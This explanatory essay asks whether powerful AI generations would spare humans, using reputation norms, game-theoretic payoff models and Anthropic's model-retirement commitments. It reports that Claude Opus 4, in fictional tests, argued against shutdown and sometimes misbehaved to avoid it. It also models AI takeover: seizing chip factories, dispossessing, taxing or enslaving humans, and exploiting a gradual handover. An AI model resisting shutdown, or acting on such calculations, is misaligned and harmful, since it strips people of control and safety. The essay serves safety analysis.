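Unlike most weak parties, humans might also be dangerous, because people who built one AI could build a rival to it. Suppose the first AI generation gives up 1 unit by sparing humans and expects 4.5 in return from its successor. If humans left to themselves have a 20% chance of building a rival that would take the 10 units the AI owns, that risk lowers its expected payoff by 2. Sparing them still leaves it with an expected net gain of 1.5, but if the chance were above 35%, it would do better by attacking.

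An AI that saw humans as a threat could remove that threat without killing anyone, by taking over chip factories and data centres. The norm of sparing predecessors lets them keep what they need, and an AI could argue that nobody needs a chip factory. Humans might therefore lose the means to build AI even if every generation kept the norm.

### Humans' own standing

Whether humans would be in good standing depends on whom the norm protects. If it protects only predecessors, killing animals doesn't break it. If it protects every weaker creature, and those who can't contribute always count as innocent, as in Sugden's revised rule for sick pay, humans have committed an enormous number of offences by killing animals.

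An AI that wanted human land would have a motive to choose the wider norm, but it would then have to follow that norm itself. If it dispossessed humans for their cruelty to animals and then cleared the forests for solar panels, its successor would have little reason to accept the excuse.

Standing rules also let an offender make amends. Humans could do this by treating animals better. Doing so while they still have the power to choose would be more convincing evidence of their character, since good behaviour after losing that power would show very little.

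### What companies do with retired models

Humans also have power over today's AI models, which a later AI might regard as its ancestors. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. With the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, Anthropic could run a retired model again.

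Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model.

Anthropic's reasons included research, users' attachment to models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the tests left it no other option, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down.

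Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's whole retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The model had asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic did not promise the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one.

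Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, judged that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. When OpenAI (2026) announced the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it explained the decision in terms of its users. The company had withdrawn the model once before and restored it because some subscribers wanted more time and liked its warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

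In October 2026 Anthropic added a rule to its *Usage Policy* forbidding "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule took effect on 12 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026). It covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* lists ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing among the exceptions. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

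Some people think such protection is unwise. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who says that AIs can't suffer and that giving rights to something likely to become far more capable than people is "a recipe for disaster". The reputation argument doesn't depend on whether he is right about suffering. A successor could hold a model's deletion against humans even if the model felt nothing, or it could see today's chatbots as no more its ancestors than pocket calculators are.

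Häggström's *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the model turned out to have severely dangerous abilities, because criminals might steal the weights or an AI might smuggle them out. A stronger AI could use the same reasoning against humans.

So far, companies decide when to retire a model, and its successor has no say. These decisions therefore add to humans' record but aren't evidence of how one AI generation would treat another. *Model weight preservation* considers Anthropic's promise to preserve weights a good precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the models much. The precedent may matter more to humans' reputation than the benefit does, although a promise that takes little effort to keep is weak evidence of good character.

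### Restraint without reputation

Humans might not need a good reputation if an AI gained more by leaving them productive. In Thompson's model, the AI wants zinc that humans own. Thompson ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

The AI gets 10 if it steals the zinc unpunished and 6 if it buys it, but loses 5 if humans punish the theft. Humans lose 8 if they don't respond to the theft. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would leave them only 3 worse off, they will punish it, and the AI buys the zinc because it expects to be punished for stealing. If punishment would leave them 9 worse off, they don't respond, and the AI steals the zinc.

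**Exit to rivals.** Now the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move their production to a rival AI that takes less. If the first AI steals everything, it gets 10 at once and only 2 in each later period, because people leave. If it merely skims, it gets 6 in every period. Let S be the gain from stealing everything, T the gain from skimming, s what the AI gets in later periods after stealing everything, and δ the value today of one unit in the next period. The AI skims if

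δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least 0.5. A less patient AI steals everything in the first period, and exit protects humans only afterwards.

If humans cannot leave, the same inequality applies for a different reason. If the AI takes everything people have, they produce less and its later income falls. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. It might even commit to a fixed tax or a cap on what it takes, if this persuaded people to produce more.

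**Trade on credit.** Suppose the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, who produce just enough to live on. There is almost nothing to steal, so if the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Humans then deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Suppose the zinc is worth 6 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and the AI could gain 3 by ignoring humans and working on something else. It pays in advance if it values 6 units at delivery at least as much as 3 today. Otherwise it leaves humans alone at subsistence.

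The worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail at once. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

In a chain of AI generations, however, a successor could cut that lifespan short. If an AI has a 60% chance of losing power before the next period, a unit of future tax is worth at most 0.4 units to it today, and in the example it would then steal everything. The prospect of a successor therefore weakens the AI's stake in human output but gives it more reason to worry about its record. The last generation has no successor to judge it, but it could collect taxes for as long as humans produced something it wanted.

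### If humans have nothing to sell

Thompson uses the law of comparative advantage to defend the assumption that humans will stay useful. The law says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of processing to produce either 10 units of zinc or 100 units of engineering work. Ten people can produce the same amount of zinc in an hour but no engineering work. If the AI gets the zinc from them, it can spend the hour on engineering, so it would give them up to 100 units of engineering work in exchange.

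But those ten people also need land, food and energy. If machines using the same resources could produce 200 units in that hour, the AI would do better by evicting the people. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, and to Europeans, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks the argument from trade works for narrow AI tools, but not for AI that can do whole jobs at far lower wages than any human.

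Thompson's result no longer holds if AI can replace human workers. In the tax example, an AI that took everything got only 2 in later periods because it still relied on people to produce. If it replaces them with machines and gets 7 instead, seizing everything yields 10 now and 7 in each later period, while taxation yields 6 in every period. Taxation is then the worse choice however patient the AI is, and a patient AI gains more from dispossessing humans than an impatient one. Trade on credit also fails, because humans can withhold their labour but not their land.

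Weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks it is broadly wrong to say, as people often do, that humans don't trade with ants because they can simply take whatever ants have. One obstacle is that people can't tell an ant what they want done, whereas humans and AIs can already talk to each other. This makes trade possible, but the AI must still gain more from trading than from taking the resources that keep its partners alive.

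Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. Humans might pay it to stop, if they could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. But an AI that truly needed nothing from humans would have no use for the payment, though reputation could still protect humans.

### What being spared could mean

Even a successful norm could leave humans with anything from bare survival to control of their own affairs. The arguments support some of these outcomes better than others:

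| What humans would have | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Stored genomes and records, with no living people | An AI that copies how companies store retired models |
| A small population at subsistence | An AI that keeps its creators alive to impress strangers |
| Food, healthcare and schooling in captivity | Thompson's patient AI, if it enslaves people and care makes them more productive |
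| Part of what they produce | Thompson's patient AI, if it taxes people |
| Secure property | Credible sanctions, shared law or a strict sparing norm |
| Self-government | No model directly |

The first row shows a danger in the way companies treat old models. Anthropic can restart a stored model. An AI that could recreate humans from stored data might claim that it had spared them in the same sense, but few people would accept this as survival.

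Freedom and wealth don't always go together. In Thompson's scenarios, an AI that ignores humans would leave them poor but free to govern themselves, while the patient slave-owner might keep them healthy and educated. Thompson points out that self-interest would discourage the owner from pointless cruelty, since torture reduces output. But self-interest would also give the owner no reason to look after anyone who could not work.

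An AI would have a stronger reason to grant self-government if its successor was likely to copy whatever it did. Suppose leaving humans self-governing means giving up 1, and keeping a few of them alive means giving up only 0.01. For the AI itself, keeping its independence under its successor is worth 10 and bare survival is worth 2. If p is the chance that its successor will copy its conduct, and would otherwise leave it with nothing, self-government is the better choice when

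10p − 1 > 2p − 0.01,

which requires p to be above about 12%. This is an illustration rather than a published result, and it fails if the successor gives AIs more than it thinks humans deserve. It also leaves out the danger that self-governing humans might build a rival.

### Measures humans could take now

The most developed proposal is to put humans and AIs under the same law. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have something to lose in a rebellion and, like other owners, would fear being next if expropriation became normal. Companies would also have a commercial reason to make AIs well disposed, because they would have to persuade the AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them.

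Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs sue those who harm them. According to *AI rights for human safety*, a summary of their article, a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little on its own for human safety. Anthropic's ban on cruelty is a mild version of such a right, so although it may help humans' reputation, it gives AIs little reason to avoid conflict with humans.

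Shared law protects humans only if AIs continue to need it and don't rewrite it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one AI might dominate all the others, or that several might merge or build a single successor to represent them. In either case, they would no longer need law to settle disputes among themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents may come to write, interpret and enforce law as well as use it. Even if humans keep all their current legal rights at first, they could later lose them through a lawful vote.

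Integration would make such a vote harder to organise, for the reasons Hanson gives about attacks on well-integrated groups. Humans could therefore encourage joint ownership, mixed workplaces and contracts that are expensive to unwind. But these ties depend on humans having something to offer, and an AI might replace a human partner as easily as a company changes suppliers. Integration will probably help most in the early years, when AIs still rely on people for many things.

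Lasting records would help if a later AI generation cared about how earlier ones had behaved. Before losing power, humans could make a detailed inventory of what they own and how they live, so that a successor could see what had gone missing. Rival groups should each hold a copy, with no expiry date. Stored AI models could also provide evidence, because a successor could run them and ask how humans had treated them. But whoever controlled the archive might alter the models or keep only the grateful ones. Anthropic has promised to store its models only for as long as the company exists, which may not be long enough to cover even the next few AI generations.

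A gradual transfer of power would preserve credible sanctions for longer and give humans time to learn which AIs kept their word. But an AI could also exploit it by taking a little at a time. Suppose an AI takes 2 units from humans with each theft, and punishing a theft would leave them 3 units worse off. Humans lose less by letting any one theft pass, but after ten thefts they have lost 20. Punishing the first theft would be better if it stopped the rest, so humans need to decide in advance which powers they will not give up and enforce those limits even when a violation seems minor.

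Slowing the handover could also weaken the effect of reputation, because an AI generation that stayed in power for decades would care less about how its successor would judge it. Humans could avoid this by handing over authority in stages without giving any one generation a long period of unchallenged rule, but they would then need to make sure the current AIs could not stop them from building successors.

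### A supplement to work on AI values

The most serious objection to all these measures is that they might distract from the effort to make AIs care about humans. If governments and companies believed that self-interest would keep AIs peaceful, they might spend less on that effort and build powerful systems sooner.

Relying on reputation and law to protect humans could backfire. Suppose that, even with full effort to make AIs care about humans, there is a 20% chance that the first powerful AIs will not. If reputation and law restrained 30% of such AIs, the danger would fall to 14%. But if people counted on this protection and neglected AI values, the chance of building uncaring AIs might rise to 30%. The danger would then be 21%, slightly higher than with full effort and no such protection.

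Writers who expect an AI to have selfish reasons for preserving its creators generally reply that they are offering a supplement to work on values. In the example, the extra protection is worthwhile as long as the chance of building uncaring AIs stays below about 29%. Some of the measures, such as keeping old weights and storing several copies of a record, also require so little money or research time that they would hardly compete with work on values.

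The two approaches can also cover each other's weaknesses. Good values would matter most in the last generation, which has no successor to fear, while reputation might restrain an earlier generation whose training had gone wrong. But loyalty to its maker would not be enough for a successor to support the norm. It would also have to care about humans and be willing to act against a maker that had harmed them.
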